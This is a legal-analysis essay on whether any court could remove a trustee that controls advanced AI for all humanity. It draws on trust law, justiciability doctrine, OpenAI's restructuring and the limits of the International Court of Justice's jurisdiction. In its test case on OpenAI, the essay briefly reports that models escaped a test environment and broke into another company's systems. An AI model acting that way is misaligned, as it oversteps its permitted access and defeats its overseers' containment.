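# Whether Any Court Could Remove a Trustee Holding Advanced AI for All Humanity

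## What a claim to remove humanity's trustee would ask of a court

A trustee for humanity is a person or body that controls advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under a duty to act for the benefit of all people. The company OpenAI already describes its purpose in nearly those terms, and researchers have drafted plans that would give the role to an international organisation. The idea draws on trust law, under which judges have long been able to remove trustees. Removal means an order or decision that ends the trustee's right to hold its position. Whether any court could remove a trustee for humanity depends on trust law, company law and international law.

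### Trusts and promises

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds and manages property, and other people, the beneficiaries, are entitled to benefit from it. When a parent leaves money with a bank to manage for a young child, the bank is the trustee, the child is the beneficiary, and the parent, who created the trust, is the settlor. In *Re Marshall's Will Trusts* (1945), an English judge, Cohen J, adopted a textbook definition of a trust as an obligation that binds the trustee to deal with property under his control for the benefit of the beneficiaries, "any one of whom may enforce the obligation".

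A charitable trust serves a public purpose rather than named people, and a public official, usually an attorney general, can enforce it. A trust for all humanity would look more like a charity than a family trust. The Delaware Department of Justice took a similar view of OpenAI, which began as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the department identified OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

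The reason to hold advanced AI in trust is the power it might give whoever controls it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. If one country or firm controlled such a system, everyone else would depend on that controller's choices. Forethought favours shared control by several governments because it thinks this would lower the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, carry more legitimacy and make a formal sharing of benefits more likely. Trusteeship responds to the same worry differently, by having a small group run the technology and giving outsiders a legal claim on how it does so.

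Trust law is an imperfect fit because it deals with property, and "control of advanced AI" is not a single piece of property. The nearest equivalents are the voting shares in an AI company, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the intellectual property and the data centres. A claimant would have to specify which of these the trustee holds for others.

A bigger difficulty is that people, and governments especially, use the word "trust" for promises that no judge will enforce. The leading English example is *Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)* (1977). A colonial mining law of 1928 provided for phosphate royalties from Ocean Island, in the Pacific, to be held "in trust" for the islanders, who later sued the British Crown as their trustee. Megarry V-C distinguished trusts "in the lower sense", which courts enforce, from trusts "in the higher sense", which are government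 obligations for which governments answer only politically. He put the royalties in the higher category, so the islanders' claim failed.

Governments do not always avoid liability this way. In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court held the Crown liable for leasing out land that an Indigenous band had surrendered to it, on terms very different from those the band had discussed. So if a president announced that the country's AI belonged to all humanity, a judge would still have to decide whether the announcement created a legal duty or a political one.

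### How courts remove ordinary trustees

When asked to remove a trustee, judges in much of the common law world start from *Letterstedt v Broers*, an 1884 appeal from the Cape of Good Hope to the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from British colonies. Jacob Letterstedt, a Swede who owned a brewing and distilling business in the Cape, died in 1862 and left most of his estate in trust for his only daughter. As safeguards, he named three executors, who were to settle disputes by majority, and provided for two inspectors to examine the accounts twice a year. But two of the executors had died by 1866, and the third, a company called the Board of Executors, carried on alone. It managed one branch of the business through its own directors and chose inspectors connected with itself.

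The daughter's side first sued over excessive commissions, and in 1874 the Board agreed to refund £21,000. In 1878 the daughter, then twenty-five, sued again, accusing the Board of corrupt misconduct and asking the Cape court to remove it. The Cape court refused, but the Privy Council ordered the removal even though it found the fraud charges unproven. It left her to pay her own costs of the appeal, partly because she had persisted in those charges.

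The judges reasoned that the power to remove trustees supports the court's main duty to see trusts properly carried out. Its purpose is not to punish, so a trustee may have to go even when the accusations against it fail. The judges declined to lay down any general rule except that "their main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries". Friction between trustee and beneficiary was not enough by itself. It counted against the Board because the Board's own overcharging had helped to cause it, and because the will's safeguards had failed while difficult duties might still lie ahead. The order directed the Cape court to remove the Board, appoint proper replacements and transfer the trust property to them.

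The barrister Philippe Kuhn (2026), in *In praise of Schumacher*, still treats *Letterstedt* as the leading case. English courts can remove trustees both under a 1925 statute and through their inherent authority over trusts, and Kuhn finds the position much the same in several leading offshore jurisdictions. The test for removal is broad, but he thinks full trials over it have become too common and urges judges to take a more economical and restrained approach.

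American law has turned the same principles into a list. Section 706 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute for states to adopt, allows a settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary to ask for removal, and allows a court to act without any request. It gives four grounds:

- The trustee has committed a serious breach of trust.
- Co-trustees cooperate so badly that the running of the trust suffers substantially.
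- The trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective, and removal is best for the beneficiaries.
- Circumstances have changed substantially, or all the qualified beneficiaries (roughly, those with a current or next-in-line interest) ask for removal. The court must also find that removal is best for all the beneficiaries and consistent with the trust's material purposes, and that a suitable successor is available.

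By March 2021, 35 states and other jurisdictions had enacted the Code, according to testimony before the Hawaii State Legislature (2021), but the details vary. Under the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee*, in force since May 2025, a beneficiary must be "qualified" to request removal.

Several points in the commissioners' official comments would bear on an AI trustee. Small breaches can add up to a serious one. Failure to keep beneficiaries informed is an especially good reason for removal, because it can hide worse breaches and leave people unable to protect themselves. The beneficiaries' "interests" are those defined by the terms of the trust, not by the beneficiaries themselves, so a worldwide poll against the trustee would prove little on its own. Courts also give weight to the settlor's choice, which traditionally makes a trustee picked by the settlor harder to remove than one picked by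 a judge.

### Removal compared with other remedies

Removal is only one of ten remedies in the Uniform Trust Code, and most of the others leave the trustee in place. A court can order the trustee to pay damages, or issue an injunction that requires or forbids a particular act. It might, for instance, forbid a company to release a certain model. Suspension comes closer to removal, as does the appointment of a "special fiduciary", a person who takes over the property and runs the trust under the court's authority. A court can use either measure while a removal claim is pending. That could be important for a fast-moving technology, since the *Letterstedt* litigation ran for almost six years from the daughter's second action to the final ruling.

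A trustee can sometimes be removed without a court. The ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees* explains that a trust's own terms may provide for removal and that some statutes let the settlor and all the beneficiaries agree on it, whereas removal "for cause" is a matter for a court. When another body has already removed the trustee, a judge who hears a challenge has to decide only whether that body had the power and used it lawfully. For example, the United Nations General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia in 1966, and the International Court of Justice later gave its opinion on the consequences. A court with no power to remove a trustee might still be able to confirm that another body has done so validly.

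### Three test cases

The obstacles depend on the kind of trustee, so it helps to consider three kinds. "Home state" means the state where the trustee is incorporated or based, or the trustee itself if it is a state.

Test case A is a US company whose charter commits it to humanity's benefit, as OpenAI's does. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In October 2025 it reorganised into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside returns to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation owns only 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but the foundation has control through other rights. The Delaware Department of Justice secured a commitment that the foundation alone would appoint the company's directors and could also remove them, and that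 a safety committee of the foundation's board could halt the release of a model. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) records that this rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is legally binding.

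The trustee here is best understood as the foundation, acting through its board. To remove it, a court would have to replace the foundation's directors or move its controlling shares to another body. OpenAI is a corporation, not a trust, so section 706 offers only an analogy. A claimant would have some evidence to cite. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, noted in September that all but one member of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board. That recalls Letterstedt's executors, who chose inspectors connected with themselves. The group also pointed to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that there was no need to stop it.

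In its defense, the foundation could cite testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He said in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that the company had not resisted. Public information does not show what the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, and a judge would need to know that before deciding whether the foundation had persistently failed in its duty or had only lapsed briefly that summer.

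Test case B is a major power's government that runs its own AI project and claims to do so for everyone. The case is hypothetical, but Forethought treats a US-only government project as one of the main alternatives to an international one. The state would be both trustee and home state, so a claimant in its national courts would be asking the state's own judges to remove it as trustee. The project might also have no founding deed, only a statute or a speech, and the government could argue, as the Crown did over Ocean Island, that it had accepted only a political responsibility.

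Some plans fall between a national project and an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms to carry out the largest training runs. How its founders set up the partnership would determine whether a court should treat it as a government project or a separate organisation.

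Test case C is a treaty organisation that holds AI for its members. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for international AI bodies, though many of these bodies would only advise or set standards. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early proposal for a stronger body. It describes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits among the states that signed.

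Forethought's plan is more detailed and includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation. The new organisation would own the models it developed. Its stated aim is to benefit all humanity, but member countries would hold the votes, with 52% for the United States. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible option. Major decisions, including enforcing the organisation's agreements and amending the treaty, need two thirds of the vote, so the United States could block any of them alone. The draft names no court and has no procedure for removing the organisation from its role, so a claimant would have to find both elsewhere.

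### What a court would need

The Privy Council could remove the Board of Executors because the Cape court had authority over a Cape company, the daughter was entitled to sue, and local officials could transfer the property. Nobody in the case had reason to dispute these points. A claim against a trustee for humanity would have to establish each of the following.

- A standard to apply. The judges need a legal test, such as the welfare of the beneficiaries or a serious breach of duty, that they can apply to evidence without simply making policy.
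- Jurisdiction over the trustee. Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to decide a given dispute between given parties. A company usually cannot refuse it in its home state's courts, but states and international organisations often can.
- A claimant with standing. Standing is a claimant's legal entitlement to bring a particular claim. When the beneficiaries are all people, the law has to settle who among them, or which official or state, may sue for the rest.
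- Impartiality. The judges must be able to rule against the trustee even if it is their own government or their country's most valuable company, and people elsewhere must have grounds to believe that they would.
- An order that takes effect. Someone must be able to make the trustee give up control, and a fit successor must be ready to take it. With AI the handover has to cover every copy of the weights, since a trustee that kept one would have lost its title and not its power.

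## Whether a duty to humanity gives judges a standard to apply

A dispute is justiciable if it is suited to decision by a court applying legal standards. A sceptic could argue that no claim to remove a trustee for humanity would ever qualify, whichever court heard it. The argument has three steps:

1. A judge may remove a trustee only by applying a legal standard to evidence.
2. A duty to act "for the benefit of humanity" supplies no such standard, because people disagree about what benefits them.
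3. So a judge who removed a trustee for breaching that duty would be making policy, which is the job of governments and voters.

Few lawyers would dispute the first step. The welfare test in *Letterstedt* is broad, but the judges had one family's interests to consider and a record of overcharging to examine. The other two steps need more support, and the sceptic can find some in trust law, legal philosophy and American constitutional law.

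### Why judges might refuse to decide

In 1801 an Englishwoman willed the remainder of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her next of kin challenged the gift in the High Court of Chancery, in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. The bishop claimed nothing for himself, so the dispute was over whether he held the money for charity or for the relatives. The relatives' lawyers argued that the words were too vague for any court to carry out. They pointed out that "liberality" had once covered combats between gladiators and might now cover a public exhibition of pictures.

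The relatives won in 1804 and again on appeal in 1805. Lord Eldon, who heard the appeal as Lord Chancellor, explained that a court must be able to control any trust, which includes correcting a trustee who manages it badly and carrying out the trust itself if the trustee dies. The court can do neither without knowing what the trust is for. The same reasoning applies to removal, because judges cannot decide when to remove a trustee if they cannot tell good administration from bad. If an AI trust failed on this ground, its assets would normally return to whoever had contributed them, leaving humanity without a trustee.

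The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller had a more general reason for keeping some problems away from judges. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller 1978) defines adjudication by the guaranteed chance it gives each side to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Fuller considered a task unsuited to courts if that chance would lose its meaning. He thought this was true of "polycentric" tasks, in which every choice affects all the others. One of his examples was a collection of paintings that a Mrs Timken left to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that received the Renoir might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither museum could sensibly argue for one painting at a time.

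Fuller also imagined courts setting all wages and prices. A rise in the price of aluminium would change the proper price of dozens of steels and plastics, and each of those changes would have further effects. A rise of three cents would affect different people from a rise of five, so the judge could not determine who should be heard. Fuller compared this to a spider's web, where pulling one strand spreads tension through the whole web and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension.

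Running advanced AI for everyone would involve many choices like these. If the trustee gives more computing capacity to drug discovery, it has less for crop research or for defending hospitals against hackers, and each split leaves different people worse off. Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable for handling strongly polycentric problems. On that view, the trustee should allocate the capacity, or the interested parties should bargain over it, without a judge.

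American constitutional law adds a concern about the place of judges in government. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Carr* (1962), Tennessee voters complained that the state still distributed seats in its legislature under a statute of 1901. The number of eligible voters had since grown from under half a million to more than two million, and some counties had grown much faster than others. A lower court dismissed the suit as political. The Supreme Court let it proceed, but Justice Brennan's majority opinion listed six features that can make a question unsuitable for federal judges:

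- The Constitution commits the issue to another branch of government.
- Judges have no "discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it.
- Judges could not decide it without first making a policy choice that is not theirs to make.
- A ruling would show a lack of respect for another branch.
- There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made.
- Different branches might cause embarrassment by giving different answers.

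The second and third features closely match the sceptic's argument. The Court relied on the first and second in *Nixon v. United States* (1993), a case about removal from office. Walter Nixon, a federal judge convicted of lying to a grand jury, complained that a Senate committee, rather than the full Senate, had heard the evidence at his impeachment trial. The Constitution gives the Senate the "sole Power to try" impeachments, and the Court held that the word "try" was too imprecise for judges to review the Senate's procedure. By analogy, if a founding text gave one political body the sole power to remove an AI trustee, judges might have little to review.

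### Where the argument overreaches

In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), Sir William Grant accepted that a gift for a charitable purpose, "however general", does not fail for uncertainty. The King or the court directs how to apply it. The bishop's lawyers cited an older gift to "the poor in general". Not every poor person in the kingdom could share in it, so the court had used the money to maintain forty poor boys at Christ's Hospital, a charity school. The gift to the bishop failed because "benevolence and liberality" included purposes that the law did not count as charity.

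The founders of an AI trust could therefore keep it from failing, as the bishop's trust did, by tying "the benefit of humanity" to purposes that the law already recognises as charitable, such as relieving poverty. This would make the trust valid, but a judge would still have no way to tell whether the trustee had chosen wisely between two good causes.

Fuller's objection also has limits, as he recognised. He called the distinction "a matter of degree", because almost every lawsuit has polycentric elements. A ruling that a railway was negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing may imply that it needs underpasses along the whole line, and building them all might cause more deaths than it prevented. Courts decide such cases anyway, and Fuller objected only when the polycentric elements predominate.

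Conflicts between people's interests need not dominate a removal case, because the judge can decide whether one trustee stays or goes without working out the best use of every computer. Self-dealing, breach of a written term, refusal of supervision and incapacity are all grounds that a judge can assess without ranking everyone's interests. For example, a trustee that has lost control of its model to thieves cannot serve anybody's idea of human welfare. Choosing the successor is harder, because each candidate would favour different people, but the founders could name a replacement in advance or a body to select one.

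Brennan wrote that the political question doctrine covers "political questions", not "political cases", and he traced it to the relationship between federal judges and the other branches of the federal government. Neither Tennessee's government nor OpenAI's foundation is one of those branches, so the doctrine should give the foundation little protection in test case A unless a federal decision is also at stake. It would be a serious obstacle in test case B if the trustee were the US government. Even then, the US Supreme Court said in *Nixon* that judges may review official action that crosses "identifiable textual limits".

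International judges have been less wary of politics. In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It requested an advisory opinion, which is not binding in itself, and some states urged the judges to decline. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) the ICJ replied that a question with political aspects is still a legal question if it asks judges to assess conduct against legal obligations. It added that the political motives behind the request were irrelevant. The Court also quoted one of its earlier opinions, which suggested that legal advice may be especially necessary when political considerations are prominent.

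A question about AI is therefore not unfit for judges merely because governments care about it, but judges may still be unable to answer it. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, according to the United Nations' summary, the judges agreed by thirteen votes to one to give the opinion, then split seven to seven on the hardest point. On the president's casting vote, the Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful but that it "cannot conclude definitively" about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Judges could likewise agree to hear a claim against an AI trustee but find no rule for the emergency that prompted it.

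The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change shows how judges can make a broad duty more precise. The Court treated states' duty to prevent significant harm to the environment as a duty of "due diligence". A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. Diligence includes taking precautions, assessing risks, taking account of scientific information and international standards, and consulting other states where appropriate. A judge could assess an AI trustee's conduct in a similar way, without having to decide which outcome would have been best for humanity.

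The sceptic's third step also assumes that governments and voters will take everyone's interests into account. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the European Court of Human Rights addressed this point in a 2024 climate case against Switzerland. The court observed that children and future generations cannot take part in the political decisions that will affect them most, and it used this disadvantage to justify looser rules on who may sue. Foreigners are in much the same position when another country's government runs an AI project on their behalf. Their exclusion is a good reason for a court to hear them, but it does not give the court a basis for deciding the case.

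### The theory that states are already trustees

Some legal scholars think governments owe duties to humanity even if nobody has drawn up a trust. Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three grounds for treating states as trustees of humanity as well as of their own people. First, people cannot govern their own lives if foreign governments keep making decisions that shape those lives. Second, every person has equal moral worth, so a state must justify treating outsiders differently from its own people. Third, each state has exclusive use of part of an earth that belongs to everyone.

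The resulting duties are modest, and a state may still put its own citizens first. It must take foreigners' interests into account, give those affected by its policies a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them where it loses nothing by doing so, or in a catastrophe even where it loses something. These duties bind courts as well as legislatures and governments, but Benvenisti left open which national or international courts should enforce them. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the research project he directed reports that states already have some legal duties towards outsiders.

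In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent tie such duties more closely to a state's right to rule. A fiduciary, such as a guardian, holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. They argue that a state's authority under international law depends on fulfilling duties of this kind, above all by respecting human rights.

The theory gained some judicial support in 2025, when the ICJ described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his account and develops it in ways he had not foreseen. But the Court used the idea only as a guide to interpreting other rules. States must have "due regard" for future generations when carrying out their existing duties, and Lawrence worries that governments could treat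 this as a formality. A government running an AI project could likewise state that it had considered the rest of the world and then carry on as before.

Other critics distrust the word "trustee". *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2015) discusses several of them. The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice shows that talk of humanitarian trusteeship served the economic interests of empires. Evan Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman examine how European powers applied the concept to indigenous peoples. David Dyzenhaus recalls the warning of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist, that whoever invokes humanity has already decided what humanity requires. Schmitt's warning resembles the sceptic's second step, except that in his version the trustee turns a private view of the good into policy.

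Benvenisti accepts that trusteeship has an ugly history but keeps the word for that reason. People who know how rulers have abused trusteeship will watch their trustees closely, and he thinks trustees should have to prove that they are serving others. This is a reasonable answer to the critics, but it does not give judges the power to remove a trustee. Benvenisti means trust in a general sense, not the detailed trust law of property. He quotes John Locke on the power to remove a legislature that betrays its trust, but Locke gave that power to the people. In test case B, the theory could help a claimant argue that a government had to hear foreigners before acting, but it would not show that a court could take the project away from the government.

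### Four decisions by an AI trustee

In *Baker v. Carr*, the Court asked whether judges can identify the duty, determine whether someone has breached it, and shape a remedy. These questions could also help sort disputes over a duty to humanity.

Suppose a trustee holding advanced AI also owns a drug company, and lets that company use the model for a tenth of what everyone else pays. A court could readily decide this case. Trust law generally forbids trustees to profit from dealing with themselves unless the trust's terms, the beneficiaries or a court allow it. The judge would have to read the terms and compare the two prices. Repayment might be enough after a single sale, but a pattern of such sales, or an attempt to hide them, would support removal.

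A trustee that delays a medicine for safety reasons is much harder to judge. Suppose the model has designed a promising drug, and the trustee withholds the design for a year because the same methods could help someone make a toxin. Some patients die who might have lived, but the trustee believes it has prevented more deaths. Nobody can prove either number, and a three-month delay would have put different people at risk. A judge could identify a duty of care, but reasonable experts would disagree about whether the trustee had breached it.

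The court could still ask whether the trustee had assessed the risk, consulted outsiders and acted honestly. If the trustee had not assessed the risk, or wanted to protect a rival drug it owned, the claim would be for neglect or self-dealing. Otherwise the judge should leave the trustee in place, even if most judges would have released the drug sooner. The law of the sea similarly bars the judges of its seabed chamber from substituting their discretion for that of the International Seabed Authority.

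The clearest case for a court would be a trustee that refuses an audit required by its founding terms, such as an inspection of its computers every six months. The judge would have to interpret a clause and find out what happened. The trustee might claim an exception, perhaps because the inspectors lacked security clearance, but that would also depend on the wording. The court could order the trustee to admit the inspectors and remove it if it still refused. A refused audit can conceal something worse, as can a failure to inform beneficiaries, which the Uniform Trust Code's official comment singles out.

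A trustee that favours its home state in a crisis falls somewhere in between. For example, during a worldwide wave of cyberattacks, it might be able to defend only some of the hospitals that need help, and protect those at home first. Benvenisti's theory would allow a government some preference for its own citizens. Trust law is stricter because it requires a trustee to be impartial between beneficiaries, although this need not mean equal shares. The wording of the trust would probably decide the case. If it required the trustee to allocate help by the number of patients at risk, a judge could check the figures. If it required only that the trustee benefit humanity, the judge could condemn an order to ignore foreign hospitals altogether, but could not easily determine how much preference for those at home was too much.

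### Secret and technical evidence

Judges can still decide a dispute that involves technical evidence. In the climate opinion, the ICJ could set a general standard of conduct partly because the risk was "indisputably established". It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Experts disagree far more about the risks of advanced AI. This weakens any claim that depends on those risks, including the medicine case, but the audit case needs hardly any scientific evidence.

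One set of events can raise both kinds of question. In the Hugging Face incident, a judge would need expert help to decide whether OpenAI's staff were wrong to advise in June that there was no need to stop the test. But if a company rule required staff to report the suspicious activity to the safety committee, the judge could check the company's records to see whether they had.

Secrecy is the more serious problem, because adjudication as Fuller described it requires that each side can argue about the proofs. The trustee in the medicine case might say that explaining its decision would teach people to make the toxin. A government that protected its own hospitals first might say that it acted on intelligence reports. The claimant cannot test material that only the judge sees, and if neither sees it, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

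Normally a claimant must prove a breach, so a trustee could win by staying silent. Requiring trustees to justify themselves, as Benvenisti thinks they should, would prevent this, but an honest trustee could then be removed for keeping a secret it was right to keep. Secrecy is less of a problem in the other two cases, because courts that hear commercial disputes already handle confidential prices, and inspectors who have been turned away can testify to that without revealing anything about the model.

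## The International Court of Justice hears only states, and only with their consent

Judges could decide whether a trustee had refused an audit, but the claimant would first need a court with power over that trustee. The ICJ is the obvious candidate because its fifteen judges each come from a different country. It gives advisory opinions, but it could bind a trustee only through a judgment in a contentious case, which is a dispute between parties. The Court's Statute, a treaty annexed to the UN Charter of 1945, sets the rules on who can take part.

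### Only states can be parties

Article 34 of the International Court of Justice's Statute begins: "Only states may be parties in cases before the Court." A patient, a charity or a rival company therefore cannot bring a claim there, and no one can sue OpenAI, its foundation or an international organisation there. Letterstedt's daughter could not have brought her case there, both because she was a private person and because the Board of Executors was a company.

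International organisations have a minor role. The Court may ask them for information, and it must accept relevant information that they offer. If the meaning of an organisation's founding treaty is in question, the Court's registrar must notify the organisation and send it the written arguments. In test case C, two members of the AI organisation argue about its conduct. The organisation could give the Court its own account, but the Court could not give judgment against it.

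### How a state consents

Every UN member is a party to the Statute, but that does not amount to consent to be sued. The international lawyer Christopher Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, sets out four ways in which a state can consent under Article 36 and the Court's practice:

- **Special agreement.** Two states agree to send the Court a dispute that has already arisen.
- **Acceptance of a filed case.** One state files a claim without any basis for jurisdiction, and the other agrees to answer it.
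- **Compromissory clause.** A treaty contains an article that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court.
- **Optional clause declaration.** A state accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes in general, with any other state that has done the same.

A government that wanted to keep control of advanced AI would be unlikely to agree to a case once a dispute had begun, so in practice a claimant would need a treaty clause or declaration already in force.

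Most declarations come with reservations, which exclude certain disputes. Penny found at least one substantive reservation in fifty-eight of seventy-four declarations. A government can write one to protect a policy it expects others to challenge. On 10 May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fishing controls in part of the northwest Atlantic. Two days later, amendments to Canadian law took effect that let it enforce those controls beyond its 200-mile fishing zone. In March 1995 its officers boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into a Canadian port. Spain sued, but the Court held that the reservation covered the dispute, so it never ruled on whether the boarding was lawful. A government planning its own AI project could exclude disputes about AI in the same way.

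Reservations also apply reciprocally, so a defendant can rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. If Canada had sued Spain over the same fishery, Spain could have relied on Canada's exclusion to contest the court's jurisdiction.

A claimant without a declaration can make one just before it sues. Iran did this in June 2023 and sued Canada the next day. Two months later, Canada barred claims from states whose declarations were less than a year old and began requiring six months' written notice of any claim. Canada can also end its own declaration immediately, so it could withdraw during the notice period, before the claimant could file. Penny therefore calls Canada's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction compulsory in name only.

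### Where the major powers stand

Iceland made a declaration on 26 February 2026, which brought the total to seventy-five, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*. That is just under 39% of the UN's 193 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council matter most here, because they include the United States and China and because each can veto enforcement. Their positions appear in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*:

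| State | Optional clause declaration |
|---|---|
| United States | None. It made one in 1946 and gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending it. |
| China | None. In 1972 the People's Republic rejected the declaration that the previous government had made in 1946. |
| France | None. It gave notice in January 1974 that it was ending its declaration. |
| Russia | None, and it has never made one. |
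| United Kingdom | In force, with reservations. The government last replaced it in February 2017. |

The British declaration is of little use to a claimant, who must give six months' notice of a claim. The government can change the declaration's terms immediately, so Penny thinks it probably has no compulsory effect either. It also excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth. It excludes claims connected with nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the other four in the table) have consented to the Court's jurisdiction and joined the case. A similar reservation for AI would let each power refuse to appear until all its rivals did.

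### How the United States withdrew

Lawsuits have repeatedly led governments to reduce their acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. France ended its declaration after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Britain added its nuclear reservation four months after it defeated a claim by the Marshall Islands about nuclear disarmament. The United States withdrew its acceptance because of a case it lost.

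In the early 1980s the United States was arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and it helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984, with a lawsuit approaching, Secretary of State George Shultz sent the UN a letter excluding disputes with Central American states from the US declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later. The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the International Court of Justice (1984) held it to that promise.

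The Court's overview of *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* describes the later steps. In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part. The case continued without it, because Article 53 of the Statute lets the Court decide against an absent party once the judges are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and the claim is well founded. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and ordered it to stop and pay reparation.

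By then the United States had given notice that it was ending its declaration. The Reagan administration had argued that the dispute was an "inherently political problem", as the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and the "World Court"* (2018) recounts. The State Department also complained that the United States could not use its acceptance to bring other countries to court, according to *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. The United States was partly responsible for this, because in its 1946 declaration it had reserved the right to decide for itself which disputes were domestic, and reciprocity gave the same right to any state it sued. *United States Should Accept by a New Declaration the General Compulsory Jurisdiction* reports law professor Thomas Franck's view that this reservation had led many governments to doubt whether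 the United States took the Court seriously.

The United States has also left some treaties with compromissory clauses. In 2005 it withdrew from an agreement that gave the Court jurisdiction over consular disputes. In 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a similar agreement on diplomatic relations and from a 1955 treaty with Iran, after the Palestinians and Iran had sued under them. But a 2008 study cited by the Congressional Research Service counted more than eighty US treaties with such clauses, so a claimant might still find one to sue under. Because the Court assesses jurisdiction at the time of filing, withdrawing from a treaty can prevent future cases but does not remove the Court's jurisdiction over a case already filed.

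### How a reservation ended Sudan's case

A state can join a treaty while rejecting the clause that sends disputes to a court. Article IX of the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the ICJ, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) entered a reservation to that article when it joined in 2005. On 5 March 2025 Sudan sued the UAE for supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that Sudan accused of systematically killing men and boys of the Masalit people in Darfur. Sudan also asked for provisional measures, urgent orders to protect a party's rights until the final judgment.

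In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), Sudan argued that the Emirates' reservation to the Genocide Convention was too vague to deny the Court jurisdiction. If it did deny jurisdiction, Sudan argued, it was invalid because it defeated the Convention's purpose. The judges rejected both arguments. They found the wording clear and reasoned that the reservation excluded one method of settling disputes but did not change the duties concerning genocide.

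On 5 May 2025 the Court refused Sudan's request for urgent orders by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven. Five of the seven judges who wanted to keep the case had voted against the urgent orders, so the closer vote was about how soon to end it. The Court took no position on Sudan's accusations, but said that states must obey the Genocide Convention whether or not they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

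An AI treaty could likewise place a clear duty on the trustee but leave claimants with no judge able to apply it. To prevent this, the founders would need to include a clause giving a court jurisdiction and ban reservations to that clause.

### When the state at fault is absent

The ICJ's ruling in *Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943* (1954) makes it difficult for a claimant that cannot sue the trustee's home state to sue an ally of that state instead. German forces had taken gold from Rome during the Second World War, and an arbitrator found that it had belonged to Albania. Britain wanted the gold because Albania owed it damages over British warships that had struck mines in the Corfu Channel. Italy wanted it as compensation for the effects of a 1945 Albanian law. France, Britain and the United States, which were responsible for distributing the gold, agreed to let the Court settle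 the matter, but Albania did not take part.

The Court declined to decide Italy's claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to that. Under the resulting Monetary Gold rule, the Court will not decide a case if an absent state's legal responsibility is the very subject of the decision.

Portugal lost a case against Australia in 1995 because Indonesia had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Portugal had sued over a treaty Australia made with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. A later summary by the International Court of Justice explains that the judges could not rule against Australia without deciding whether Indonesia had been entitled to make the treaty. Portugal relied on a duty owed to the whole international community, but this made no difference. In the United Nations'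 *Case Concerning East Timor*, the Court described the character of a duty and the need for consent as "two different things".

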